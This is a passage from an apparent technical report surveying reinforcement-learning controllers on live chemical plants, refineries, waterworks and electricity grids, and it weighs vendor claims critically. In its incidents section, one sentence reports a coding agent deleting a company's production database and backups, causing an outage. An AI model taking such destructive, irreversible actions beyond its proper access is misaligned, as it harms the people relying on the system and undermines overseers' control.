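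The column gets heat from steam, which costs money, and from waste heat, which is almost free but fluctuates. Rain or snow can also cool the column suddenly. Hiroaki Kanokogi of Yokogawa, the Japanese automation company that supplied the controller, told Koul (2022), in *AI driven solution for chemical plants is highly safe and efficacious*, that relying on waste heat could push the product outside its specification, while relying on steam gave up the savings from waste heat. Operators therefore adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, or 96 times a day.

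The staff had already tried to automate the valves with the plant's ordinary controls and with advanced process control (APC). APC is software, usually a form of MPC, that uses a mathematical model to choose setpoints for PID loops. According to Yokogawa (2022), PID control copes badly with several outside disturbances at once, and APC copes badly with rapid vaporisation or large changes in the raw material. These are general explanations from a company that sells an alternative, and the companies' accounts contain no data on how the earlier attempts performed on this column.

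### How FKDPP works

Yokogawa developed its algorithm, factorial kernel dynamic policy programming (FKDPP), in 2018 with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, from an earlier algorithm for robots. Each part of the name refers to a way of learning from fewer samples.

Dynamic policy programming limits how far the policy can change in each round of learning. If π<sub>k</sub>(*a* | *s*) is the probability of choosing action *a* in state *s* after round *k*, and *Q<sub>k</sub>* is the latest estimate of the action's value, then

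$$\pi_{k+1}(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_k(a\mid s)\,e^{\eta\,Q_k(s,a)} ,$$

where η sets the size of the change. Suppose two valve positions are equally likely, and the latest estimate puts the first ahead by 1. With η = 0.5, the probability of choosing the first rises from 50% to 62%, whereas ordinary value learning would switch to it completely. If the next estimate puts the second position ahead by 1, the probability returns to 50%. Random errors in successive estimates therefore tend to cancel out.

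The kernel is a formula for how similar two states are. The algorithm uses it to estimate the value of a new state from the values of similar states it has already sampled.

"Factorial" means that the algorithm splits the choice of action into parts, such as one for each valve. Ten valves with five positions each have about 9.8 million combinations, but an algorithm that handles each valve separately has only 50 positions to evaluate. The controller can still move all the valves at once, though it may be worse at finding combinations that work only when two valves move together.

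Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process*, tested an algorithm closely related to FKDPP that approximates the kernel with less computation. They ran it in a commercial simulator of a plant that makes vinyl acetate, an ingredient of glues and paints. Without being given a model of the process, the algorithm learned a stable policy that increased production and performed about as well as a leading model-based controller.

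Yokogawa often advertises that FKDPP needs only about 30 learning trials, and its *From Automation to Autonomy* (2026) gives 30–40 for the Yokkaichi column. Each trial is a run in a simulator and can contain many decisions, so these figures can't be compared with a count of samples from a live plant. They may also leave out preparatory work. *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control* notes that much of the time needed to set up an RL algorithm goes into tuning its settings by trial and error.

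### From the simulator to the valves

The project began in August 2020. The engineers built a simulator of the column from its design information and plant data, and trained the policy in it. They then compared the policy's choices with live data and with past records, including those from times when something had gone wrong. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, produced with Yokogawa's support, reports that they went back to training whenever the policy's behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear.

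For the next six months the policy only recommended valve settings. Operators reviewed each recommendation and entered it themselves if they agreed. The engineers then connected the policy to the valves, but kept it within fixed limits. The plant's alarms and interlocks, which automatically block or stop unsafe operations, stayed active. Operators could also switch the policy off and return to the conventional controls.

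The first test of direct control ran for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022. ENEOS Materials had set a target of at least 30 days before a scheduled shutdown, according to *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, a Chemical Processing article by a Yokogawa vice president. All the product met its specification and no operator had to take over, although some phoned a manager to ask whether they could stop the controller. The policy made 96 adjustments a day, replacing about 3,400 rounds of manual work.

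The trial resumed after the shutdown and continued for almost a year, during which the outdoor temperature varied by about 40 °C. On 30 March 2023 the companies announced that ENEOS Materials would formally adopt the controller. Yokogawa (2023) reported that steam use and the associated CO₂ emissions were 40% lower than under manual control. By 2026 the controller had been in routine use for more than four years, through regular shutdowns and maintenance. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said that the controller had caused no problems in that time.

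All these figures come from Yokogawa and its customer. Both benefit from a success, and neither has published the operating data an outsider would need to check the figures.

### What the 40% measures

A footnote to the 2023 announcement defines the baseline for the 40% saving as the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level. Later accounts describe the saving as 40% of the column's total steam. If maintaining the level took half of the column's steam, for example, a 40% cut in that half would save only 20% of the total.

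The companies don't explain how they adjusted for differences in weather, production or the supply of waste heat. If neighbouring units produced more waste heat during the trial year, the column would have needed less steam under any controller. Switching back and forth between the policy and the operators, as the Google and Trane trials did with their controllers, would have dealt with most of this problem. A full year of operation at least covers every season, and the weather alone is unlikely to explain such a large reduction.

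The comparison with manual control is also weak evidence for the value of RL in particular. Operators who adjust valves every 15 minutes have reason to keep some extra steam flowing in case the waste heat drops. Any automatic controller that reacted faster could run with less extra steam.

### Did the policy keep learning on the column?

The policy learned in a simulator, but the companies' descriptions are less clear about whether it also learned on the column. *Smart control, real impact* (Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, 2025), written by employees of Yokogawa and one of its subsidiaries, compares FKDPP to an engineer who is "constantly learning". But it also reports that the controller resumed work after a shutdown without retraining.

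Most of the evidence points to a fixed policy that people occasionally replace. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes a new version that went into service in April 2022, after Yokogawa studied the first version's behaviour and the customer's data analyses. The plant's staff were preparing another version and said they could go back to the current one if it didn't work, which suggests that the current one was a saved policy. In *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (Purdum, 2025), Yokogawa consultant Karthik Gopalakrishnan says the company trains its controllers on a separate system away from the plant. None of these accounts states that learning was switched off.

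The 2023 announcement says that the same policy stayed in use even after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown. But the April 2022 version started right after the shutdown that followed the 35-day test. The announcement may refer to a different shutdown, or "the same policy" may include the revised version. If the engineers revised the policy to suit the modified plant, its continued use would be much weaker evidence of robustness.

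The Yokkaichi column is therefore evidence that a policy trained in a simulator can control part of a hazardous process for years, but not that exploring on such a process is safe, because the policy apparently never had to explore there.

The Yokkaichi work also shows that an imperfect simulator can be good enough, although the one at Darmstadt's research factory was not. The task at Yokkaichi was narrower, since the policy moved only two valves, mainly to keep a level within about 5% of its target. The engineers also had six months of supervised operation to find and correct the simulator's mistakes.

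### A gas plant and a refinery

Yokogawa has since used FKDPP at Aramco's Fadhili Gas Plant in Saudi Arabia. The plant removes acidic gases from natural gas by dissolving them in a liquid called amine. It then heats the liquid with steam to drive the gases off, so that it can reuse the amine. Yokogawa (2025) describes several coordinated policies, each trained in a simulator, that took over this process in three phases.

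ENEOS Corporation, another company in the ENEOS group, runs two units at its Kawasaki refinery with software it developed with the Japanese AI company Preferred Networks. One unit extracts butadiene, and the other is the crude-oil distillation unit, which carries out the refinery's first separation. Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Succeed in Autonomous Operation of Petrochemical Plant* (2021) announced the first autonomous run of the butadiene unit, and its *ENEOS and PFN Begin Continuous Operation* (2023) reported that continuous autonomous operation had begun there. The software makes its predictions from 363 sensors, according to Asian Downstream Insights' *ENEOS and PFN begin continuous operation of AI-based autonomous petrochemical plant system*. Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin World's First AI-Based Autonomous Operation* (2024) covers the crude-oil unit.

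| Unit | What the software controls | How it learned | Time in service | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fadhili, acid gas removal | The core of the removal process | RL in a simulator | Announced October 2025 | 10–15% less amine and steam and about 5% less power, against an unstated baseline |
| Kawasaki, butadiene extraction | The extraction unit | Not stated | Two days in 2021, continuous since January 2023 | More economical and efficient than manual operation |
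| Kawasaki, crude-oil distillation | 13 valves, to steady 24 key quantities | Not stated | Continuous since January 2024 | More stable and efficient than manual operation |

The Fadhili results are preliminary, and Yokogawa said a detailed evaluation was still under way. The Kawasaki announcements don't describe the software as reinforcement learning, so it may work quite differently. But they do show that a refinery will let software trained on data move valves in a large process. The crude-oil unit has 930 sensors, and the software also handles switches between crude oils, which change the composition of the feed.

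The Japanese government's Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes published *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* in March 2021. Its seven examples of how to assess the reliability of AI in industrial plants included the ENEOS and JSR projects, although neither company had yet announced an autonomous run.

### Learning to predict at a waterworks

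In drinking-water treatment, researchers have tried something closer to learning on a live plant, though without giving the software control. *GVFs in the Real World* (2023) applies RL's prediction methods to a real treatment plant. A general value function (GVF) is an ordinary value function with a sensor reading in place of the reward:

$$v(s)=\mathbb{E}\!\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}\,c_{t+k+1}\;\middle|\;s_t=s\right].$$

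Here *c* could be the water's cloudiness or the pressure across a filter. With γ = 0.9, the function summarises roughly the next ten readings. The software can update it whenever a reading arrives, without waiting to see the whole future:

$$v(s_t)\;\leftarrow\;v(s_t)+\alpha\big[c_{t+1}+\gamma\,v(s_{t+1})-v(s_t)\big].$$

The term in brackets is the difference between the new estimate and the old one, and α is the fraction of that difference to correct. Suppose the old estimate is 20, the new reading is 3, and the estimate for the next state is 18. The new estimate is then 3 + 0.9 × 18 = 19.2. With α = 0.1, the stored estimate moves from 20 to 19.92.

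Water treatment is a hard test because the readings are noisy and often incomplete. The plant also switches between modes, such as producing water and backwashing (running water backward through the filters to flush them). A prediction learned in one mode may be wrong in another.

Good predictions could help an operator or a controller decide when to clean a filter or how much chemical to add. The waterworks software can keep learning in service, but it only makes predictions, so it can be wrong without spoiling any water. The Yokkaichi policy does control its plant, but it apparently doesn't learn in service.

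### Two smaller tests

Some learned policies are simple enough for engineers to read. *Trustworthy AI for Process Automation on a Chylla-Haase Polymerization Reactor* (2021) describes a method that produces a policy as a short formula that fits into an ordinary industrial controller. The formula adjusts the temperature setpoint of a benchmark reactor that makes polymers in batches. The method learned it from batch data that could be collected safely during the plant's normal operation.

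In tests at four target temperatures, the policy reduced deviations from the target by 0.3%, 30.1%, 33.5% and 37.7% compared with the default controller. In one test the default controller overshot its target by a wide margin, so better conventional tuning might also have achieved part of the improvement. The 0.3% result suggests there was little to gain where the default controller already worked well.

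Gopalakrishnan also described a trial at a Japanese craft brewery in which FKDPP cut fermentation time by 29%, from 336 hours to 240. He did not say how many batches the trial covered or give details of the comparison.

### What makes a process plant different from a cooling plant

Mistakes cost more in a process plant than in a cooling plant. A cooling plant that runs badly for an hour wastes some electricity, but an hour's output of impure butadiene has to be reprocessed or thrown away, which wastes the fuel and labour that went into it. Some materials are also dangerous. Butadiene is flammable, and the acidic gases in natural gas often include hydrogen sulphide, which is poisonous.

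The consequences of an action can also take a long time to appear. Suppose opening a steam valve changes a product's purity only after 20 minutes. A PID loop that sees no change may keep opening the valve, and then overshoot when the accumulated effect arrives. A learning controller has a similar problem if it sees only the current readings, because they don't show the effects of steam that it has already added. It also needs to know its recent actions:

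$$\tilde s_t=(s_t,\,a_{t-1},\,a_{t-2},\,\dots,\,a_{t-d}) ,$$

where *d* is the delay in steps. With five-minute steps, a 20-minute delay adds four past values of every setting. Bloor and colleagues describe an RL study of polymer production that added past data to the state for this reason. The larger state then takes more data to learn.

Process units also affect one another. *A tale of perfect fit and phantom optima* (2026) describes how the vinyl acetate process separates unreacted acetic acid from the product and sends it back to the start. The effects of a poor decision in the separation stage can therefore reach the reactor later. A controller exploring in both places has more difficulty identifying which action caused a change.

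Finally, an RL controller has stronger competition in process plants than in buildings, where it usually replaces fixed rules. Many process plants have used MPC for decades. Engineers know how to test MPC, and operators are used to it.

### Is MPC already good enough?

Engineers who have a good model have little reason to replace MPC. It builds limits into its plans, and control theory offers ways to show that it will be stable and settle exactly at a setpoint. Bloor and colleagues note that standard RL doesn't address either property by itself. Durkin and colleagues' reactor policies, for example, needed a second network to hold their targets. *Recent Advances in Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Process Control* (2025) also stresses the need for RL methods that include safety constraints.

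Simulated comparisons have not shown a large advantage in control quality for RL. *Benchmark study of reinforcement learning in controlling and optimizing batch processes* (Zhu, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) compared several RL algorithms with MPC on a bioreactor and an industrial process for making polyols, which are ingredients of plastics. RL controlled the processes about as well as traditional methods and needed less computing during operation. An MPC controller solves a planning problem at every step, while a trained policy only evaluates a formula or a network.

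MPC may take too long to solve its planning problem when the process is strongly nonlinear or when the problem includes choices such as which machines to run. RL does most of its computing in advance, and in some cases it also works better with an uncertain model. Bloor and colleagues cite a study of batch processes in which a policy was first trained on an approximate model, then adapted to the true process, and performed better than nonlinear MPC.

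Vendors also argue that RL is quicker to install. Donepudi and colleagues say a typical APC project takes seven to eight months, partly because engineers have to run step tests on the plant to build the model. But the Yokkaichi project took 18 months to reach the end of its first test, and Gopalakrishnan expected a typical FKDPP project to take one to two years. Later projects may go faster, since Yokkaichi was the first of its kind and included a six-month review, but these figures don't support a claim that RL saves time overall.

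The strongest argument for RL concerns plants for which nobody has a usable model. At Yokkaichi, the engineers did have a model of the column, the simulator they built to train the policy, although the plant is often presented as lacking one because APC had failed there. They lacked a model that their existing APC could use successfully. Nonlinear MPC might have worked with the simulator, or it might have been too slow, but the companies have not published a test of it. The result therefore shows that RL succeeded where the plant's earlier controls had failed, but it does not show that MPC in general would have failed too.

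Yokogawa's packaged version of FKDPP also requires customers to supply either a simulator or the actual machine for training, and Yokogawa doesn't guarantee that training will find the best policy. The included simulator tool handles only one input and one output, so even a two-valve column would need a separate simulator. Training on the actual machine would avoid the need for one, but on a butadiene column it would mean experimenting with a flammable product.

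A simulator learned from records is a possible compromise. Donepudi and colleagues describe how to build one from two years of a plant's records, much as DeepThermal did for coal-fired boilers. Records of manual operation should be more varied than records of operation under fixed rules, since operators who adjust valves every 15 minutes make about 70,000 rounds of adjustments in two years. But if the records are good enough to train an RL policy, engineers could also use them to fit a model for MPC.

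RL and MPC can also work together. Bloor and colleagues describe one design in which RL chooses a production schedule and MPC carries it out within the plant's limits. In another, RL updates the parameters of an MPC model as a catalyst loses its activity. In both designs, RL can improve the economics or the model while MPC continues to control the equipment, so a plant that already has MPC could try RL without giving up the controller its operators know.

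## What has been tried on electricity grids?

Grid operators have better mathematical models than most building or factory managers, but they can tolerate fewer mistakes. A bad action can take effect within seconds and cut off power to people hundreds of kilometres away. Searches of arXiv and the web, excluding news archives, found no case of a controller learning by trial and error on a live transmission grid, the high-voltage network that carries electricity across a region. The closest published work comes from control centres in China, where RL controllers learned from snapshots of a real grid and a program that calculates its power flows.

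### What grid models cover and what they miss

A power-flow calculation starts with the power that each generator produces and each town uses, then finds the voltage at every junction and the flow on every line. If a line has little resistance, the power it carries from junction *i* to junction *j* is about

$$P_{ij}\approx\frac{V_iV_j}{x_{ij}}\,\sin(\theta_i-\theta_j),$$

where *V* is the voltage at each end, θ describes the timing of the alternating voltage, and *x* is the line's reactance, its opposition to alternating current. The power entering each junction must also equal the power leaving it. Because these are physical laws with measurable constants, the calculation also works for arrangements of the grid that operators have never tried. A chiller plant's records give its managers nothing comparable.

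The calculation describes the grid after it has settled. It leaves out the first fractions of a second, when inverters (the electronics that connect solar panels and batteries) follow control logic that the grid operator may not know. It also does not show when protective relays will disconnect a line. Models of the local, low-voltage networks are often incomplete, and nobody can predict from physical laws how thousands of battery owners will respond to a price.

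Failures can also spread. Suppose three identical lines share 900 MW, and each can carry 400 MW. If one fails, the other two carry 450 MW each. If nobody reduces their load in time, a relay disconnects the second line, and the third has to carry all 900 MW.

Frequency changes even faster. When a generator fails, the grid's frequency starts to fall at a rate of

$$\frac{f_0}{2H}\cdot\frac{\Delta P}{S},$$

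where *f*<sub>0</sub> is the normal frequency, Δ*P* the lost power, *S* the capacity of the running generators, and *H* the energy stored in their rotation divided by *S*. On a 50 Hz grid with *H* = 4 seconds, losing 5% of the power makes the frequency fall by about 0.3 Hz in the first second unless other equipment responds. Solar panels store no energy in rotation, so replacing conventional generators with them lowers *H*, and halving *H* doubles the rate.

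The table sorts the main control tasks by how far one bad action can spread.

| Task | Typical actions | Usual reach of one bad action |
|---|---|---|
| Batteries and flexible demand | Charge, discharge or postpone use | The owner's site |
| Voltage on a distribution feeder, a local line serving homes and businesses | Adjust transformers, capacitors and inverters | Customers on that feeder |
| Voltage on a transmission grid | Change generators' voltage setpoints, switch capacitors | A city or district, sometimes further |
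| Rerouting power | Switch lines in substations, change generators' output | A region, if overloaded lines disconnect in turn |
| Frequency | Change generators' or batteries' output within seconds | Everything connected to the same grid |

A single home battery can do little harm, but 100,000 batteries of 5 kW each, all running the same policy, could add or remove 500 MW at once, as much as a large generator produces. Frequency control affects a smaller area on a microgrid, a local network that can run separately from the main grid.

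### Learning to Run a Power Network

RTE, which operates France's transmission grid, developed a simulator called Grid2Op and a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN). According to *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020), it did so because training on the physical network is not possible.

The competitions focus on rerouting power. In Grid2Op, each substation has two busbars, metal bars that connect lines, generators and consumers. Moving a line from one bar to the other changes the routes that power can take. This costs almost nothing, whereas paying power stations to change their output can be expensive. But the number of possible arrangements grows exponentially. For a substation with *L* lines, *G* generators and *D* consumers, Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025), in *RL2Grid*, give it as

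$$N=2^{L+G+D-1}-2^{G+D}-1 .$$

A substation that connects four lines, two generators and one consumer can be arranged in 55 ways. Some substations in the larger test grids can be arranged in more than 65,000. No known method finds the best arrangement for a large grid in reasonable time, so human operators rely on what worked before.

The first competition, in 2019, used a small network with 20 lines. According to *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019), the seven best entries mixed RL, other machine learning, expert rules and tree search, and RL did best. *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022) reports that the winners first trained their policy to imitate examples, then used a form of deep Q-learning.

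In *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge*, Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) analysed the much harder 2020 edition. The controller had to supply every consumer for a simulated week, in 2,016 steps of five minutes. It could choose from more than 70,000 switching actions and adjust 40 power outputs. A line disconnected automatically if it stayed overloaded for too long. In one track, an opponent also disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. In the other, the share of renewable energy varied between 10% and 30%, and the test used mixes that the controllers had not trained on.

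A controller could test an action in the simulator before taking it. The top ten teams in both tracks all did this, and most also used RL. A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu won both tracks, although the team had no background in electricity. Its policy proposed a small set of actions, and the controller chose among them by searching in the simulator. The team's score in the opponent track had stalled at about 45, like those of its closest rivals, until it switched to evolutionary training. This method makes random changes to many copies of a policy and moves the policy toward the copies that score best.

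Marchesini and colleagues greatly improved every RL algorithm they tested by adding simple rules that reconnect lines when possible and otherwise leave a healthy grid alone. The winners of the 2022 competition combined a learned switching policy with a conventional optimiser for power-station output. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) borrows from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, which combines learning with search.

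### What a competition score leaves out

Baidu's winning score with the opponent was 59, compared with about 25 for the organisers' expert system. A controller got 0 for doing as well as one that never acted, 80 for completing the week, and up to 100 if it also cut operating costs. The final score was the average over 24 test weeks. A controller that scored 80 in 18 weeks and 0 in the other six would average 60. The organisers had chosen difficult weeks, but a real grid that failed nearly that often would be unacceptable.

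Success rates on easier tests have the same problem. In *Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach*, Subramanian, Viebahn and Tindemans (2020) trained a policy on one week-long scenario for a small network, and it completed 965 of 1,000 others. The policy generalised impressively, but 35 failures in 1,000 weeks is about one every seven months. Viebahn works for TenneT, the Dutch and German grid operator. The team intended such a policy to suggest actions to human operators.

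The competitions also remove most of the sim-to-real gap. The controllers received complete readings of the network and checked their actions in a simulator that ran the same kind of calculation as the one that decided the result. A controller on a real grid would have to check its actions in a model that differs from the grid, using sensor data that may be late or wrong. Grid2Op also doesn't simulate what happens between its five-minute steps, so inverters can't become unstable in it.

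Scale is another obstacle. The 2020 networks had at most 118 substations, and Marchesini and colleagues note that competitors each shortened the list of possible actions in their own way, often with little explanation. Engineers also disagree about how often they can switch real equipment without wearing it out. Splitting a large grid among several learning controllers would make each problem smaller, but *MARL2Grid-TR*, a benchmark presented in 2026, found that current methods of this kind struggle under realistic conditions.

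In *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023), the 2022 winners tried to make their method more practical. Their prototype monitors a simulated grid, suggests actions in under three seconds and shows their likely effects, then waits for the operator to confirm one. They considered it still far from ready for a real control room.

### Grid Mind in Jiangsu

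Grid Mind is a voltage controller from GEIRI North America, a research institute of the State Grid Corporation of China. Diao, Wang and colleagues trained it in simulation and reported promising results in tens of thousands of scenarios on a standard 14-junction network (*Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2019).

The test was easier than one would think from that number. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control* (2020) points out that three generators in the standard network start with their voltages set above the permitted maximum, and that even the heaviest demand in the test pulls no voltage below the minimum. The controller had learned just two sets of generator setpoints that between them worked in every scenario, and an engineer could have written them down as a rule.

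A later version went into the control centre of State Grid's Jiangsu company in November 2019. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes its use on the high-voltage grid around the city of Zhangjiagang. That grid has 45 substations, about 100 lines and 12 generators in five power stations. Every five minutes, the controller received a snapshot of the grid and chose a voltage setpoint for each power station. The aim was to reduce the energy lost in the lines by at least 0.5% while keeping voltages between 97% and 107% of their nominal values and avoiding overloads.

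The controller trained on these snapshots, using the operators' own power-flow program to calculate the result of each action. In the six weeks from 3 December 2019, the team collected 7,249 snapshots. The controller found valid settings for 99.4% of them and reduced losses by an average of 3.6%. Of the 1,019 snapshots with a voltage outside its limits, the controller fully corrected 1,014 and improved the other five. Each decision took less than 20 milliseconds.

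Diao and colleagues calculated these figures. They describe the work as numerical simulation in a real-time operating environment, and don't report measurements from the grid after the generators changed their voltages. The trial shows that the software could run in a control centre on live data, but not that it controlled the grid.

The success rate may also be too high. The team made two extra copies of the data, shuffled them and used 80% for training and 20% for testing. If the originals and copies were shuffled together, about 96% of the test snapshots had a copy in the training data. Even without copies, a test snapshot would often have come five minutes before or after a training snapshot and looked much the same. The 7,249 snapshots also cover only about 60% of the five-minute intervals in that period. If the missing snapshots were harder to solve, the true success rate is lower.

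The controller learned in service, in a limited sense. The team ran three training processes at once and updated them twice a week with new snapshots, so the policy could follow changes in demand and generation. But the power-flow program, not the grid, supplied the outcome of each action. If the program modelled a line incorrectly, more training would have reproduced the error. Each snapshot was also a separate exercise, so training never included the later effects of the controller's decisions.

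The controller mostly earned negative rewards during the first 150 snapshots of training. If it had learned the same way on the real grid, taking one action every five minutes, a city would have had at least twelve and a half hours of poor voltage control.

In 2020, Diao and colleagues said a closed-loop pilot was under way in which RL would switch equipment to control voltages in a small zone. The searches for this report found no published result from it.

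### Another control centre in East China

*Perspectives on Soft Actor–Critic (SAC)-Aided Operational Control Strategies for Modern Power Systems* (2025) describes a similar system in another control centre and extends it to overloaded lines. For voltage control, the researchers trained the system on about 6,000 snapshots and tested it on about 3,000. It corrected every voltage problem in the test set within two rounds of adjustment. A second version, also designed to save energy, reduced line losses by about 1%.

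The overload experiment used 51,891 grid snapshots from January to July 2020, a third of them for testing. The controller could adjust the output of 150 generators to keep five important transmission corridors below 90% of their limits. It succeeded in at most three rounds and changed generation by no more than 5%.

The province already had automatic voltage control, which kept running underneath the new system. The design includes a kind of safety filter, a power-flow check of each suggested action on the latest data before anyone carries it out. The researchers recommend retraining daily. The paper describes the results as verified in a live operating environment, but the researchers again calculated the effects of the actions with grid-management software. They don't report whether the generators ever followed the suggestions, so the paper is evidence that the system can give advice quickly,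 but not that it has controlled the grid.

### Testing the operators' worries in New England

ISO New England runs the transmission grid in six US states. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) worked with several of its engineers on *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*, which tested concerns that operators had raised about RL. All the tests were simulated.

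To test the effect of errors in the training model, the researchers trained voltage controllers on a model of a 200-junction network in which every line's electrical properties were wrong by up to 20%, then tested them on the correct network. The controllers fixed voltage problems almost as well as those trained on the correct model, although they saved less energy. This is encouraging, but the test covered only wrong numbers in a model with the right structure. A model that omits an inverter response or a relay could produce worse controllers.

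Another worry was that lines would fail. To address this, the researchers used ISO New England's own model, simplified from about 21,000 junctions to 1,200. They trained a controller on 20 combinations of failed lines, then tested it on ten new combinations in 5,000 scenarios. It corrected the voltages in one step each time.

Operators also want to adjust as little equipment as possible, because each adjustment causes wear. In one training run, a controller adjusted an average of 16 transformers per case. Adding a small reward for leaving equipment alone reduced this to about 11. Shi and colleagues still describe the practical use of reinforcement learning on power systems as being at an early stage.

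Two years later, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) similarly describes real deployments as limited and attributes this more to the design of the whole system than to the choice of algorithm. It also notes that RL lacks firm guarantees in rare disturbances and that training on large, realistic grids often takes too much computation. The paper proposes using an RL policy for strategy and a shield to enforce the grid's physical limits.

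### Local networks, microgrids and batteries

Distribution feeders seem a better place for live learning than transmission grids. Their models are worse, so there is more to learn, and a mistake affects fewer people. In *Safe Off-policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Volt-VAR Control*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2020) explain that they use RL without a network model because such models are incomplete and inaccurate. Their algorithm controls voltage by adjusting equipment along the feeder, subject to a constraint on voltage violations.

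The published tests were run on simulated grids rather than live ones. *A Reinforcement Learning-based Volt-VAR Control Dataset and Testing Environment* (2022) offers simulated feeders and operating data based on work with the public utility in Riverside, California. *Two-Timescale Voltage Control in Distribution Grids Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the layout of a real Southern California Edison feeder, but its tests are numerical.

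Microgrids are smaller still, but their frequency can change in milliseconds. *Physically Consistent SINDy (Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics) for Microgrid Identification* (2026) compares several controllers on a four-junction test microgrid during a large disturbance. The RL controller held the frequency well for half a second, but not after the network's connections changed from those used in training. Two controllers that planned with learned models also failed, because the models had been trained only on small disturbances. A conventional PI controller, which is a PID controller without the rate-of-change term, brought the frequency back. The paper's method, which builds physical laws into the learned model, did so faster, in 56 milliseconds.

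A microgrid's operator could in principle collect data on large disturbances by causing them, but customers would notice the effects. *LLMs are Few-Shot Decision-Makers* (2026) adds that many microgrid operators lack the computers and data to train a controller on site. It proposes training one policy centrally and adapting it to many microgrids from a few examples.

Learning on live equipment is easiest to justify for batteries, since a poor decision usually costs the owner money without interrupting the power supply. But battery simulators can also be wrong, for example by ignoring the battery losses that Cubides-Herrera and colleagues mention. Suppose a battery returns 85% of the energy put into it. A policy trained without this loss could learn to buy at 10 cents per kWh and sell at 11, when each kWh sold actually costs 11.8 cents. The owner would notice the error from the first electricity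 bill and could correct it without experimenting.

### Advice for European control rooms

European grid operators have mostly worked on systems that advise control-room staff. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (2020), by Marot, Rozier and colleagues from RTE, proposed an assistant that would combine a control room's many screens and exchange information with the operator. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021) argues that existing AI models are designed with too little attention to human operators, who still make most real-time decisions.

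AI4REALNET, a European research project with a budget of about €4 million, is developing such assistants for electricity, railways and air traffic. It runs from October 2023 to March 2027, and its partners include RTE and TenneT. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* is the project's official report on the year to September 2025. It describes tests in simulated environments, with 62 performance measures and 12 scenarios. One of the project's best policies learned by imitation and outperformed the deep RL methods it was compared with.

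The electricity software, AINETUS, displays suggestions from RL policies, which operators can adopt or ignore. Another part of it tries to predict when a policy is about to fail. Bessa (2026), in *AINETUS*, said the team planned to put the parts together on a virtual machine at RTE in April 2026. The software has since become open source, and Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* reports that one of its two electricity applications concerns the move from simulation to real operation. In that application, the assistant has to cope with real-world conditions and warn the operator when its data are too poor for it to work alone. LF Energy's *AINETUS* page lists the project as a "Sandbox", an early stage of development. The published descriptions of AINETUS don't mention any learning from actions on a live grid.

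## What has gone wrong, and what does a clean record prove?

Searches in December 2026 found no public report of a learning controller causing an injury, serious damage or an outage on live infrastructure. They covered arXiv, the news and two collections of AI failures (the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor), both through web search rather than entry by entry. They did not cover process-safety investigators' archives or grid authorities' investigation reports, where a serious case might well appear.

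Researchers have disclosed plenty of smaller failures, however, and conventional automation has failed in ways that could also affect a learning controller.

### What the incident databases contain

The AI Incident Database takes its model from aviation. Its *Defining an “AI Incident”* uses the example of a small cockpit fire to distinguish an incident from an accident. The fire is an incident if the crew puts it out quickly and an accident if it burns them. By that standard, a plant has an incident whenever its fallback stops a dangerous rise in temperature, even if nobody notices any harm.

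Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has classified part of the AI Incident Database. The database's *CSETv1 Charts* lists 82 incidents in information and communication and three in manufacturing, but has no entry for energy, water or building services. None of the three manufacturing incidents met CSET's definition of AI harm, which requires a direct link between the harm and an AI system's behaviour. *CSETv0* describes an older set of 100 incidents, 15 of them near misses. Energy is not among the five most affected infrastructure sectors in that set, and the fifth has only one incident.

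The OECD counts disruption of critical infrastructure as a harm in its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, so an outage caused by a learning controller would qualify. The monitor's closest entries to such an outage concern AI's electricity use. The OECD's *AI-Induced Power Fluctuations Damage Data Center Infrastructure* (2026) describes batteries, generators and cooling units that failed or wore out early because the computing load swung sharply. No AI system was controlling the cooling in that account.

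Other near matches involve computing infrastructure. In April 2026, a coding agent built on a language model deleted a rental-management company's database and all its backups in nine seconds, causing a 30-hour outage, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). This was a serious failure of an AI system with too much access, but the agent was not controlling a physical plant.

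The closest case involves a home thermostat that learns its owner's habits. Green Building Advisor's *Nest Glitch Leaves Some Homeowners Cold* reports that some owners of the Nest Learning Thermostat lost service weeks after a software update in December. The manufacturer blamed the update, not anything the thermostat had learned. The same could happen to any thermostat that installs updates over the internet.

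### Failures that researchers disclosed

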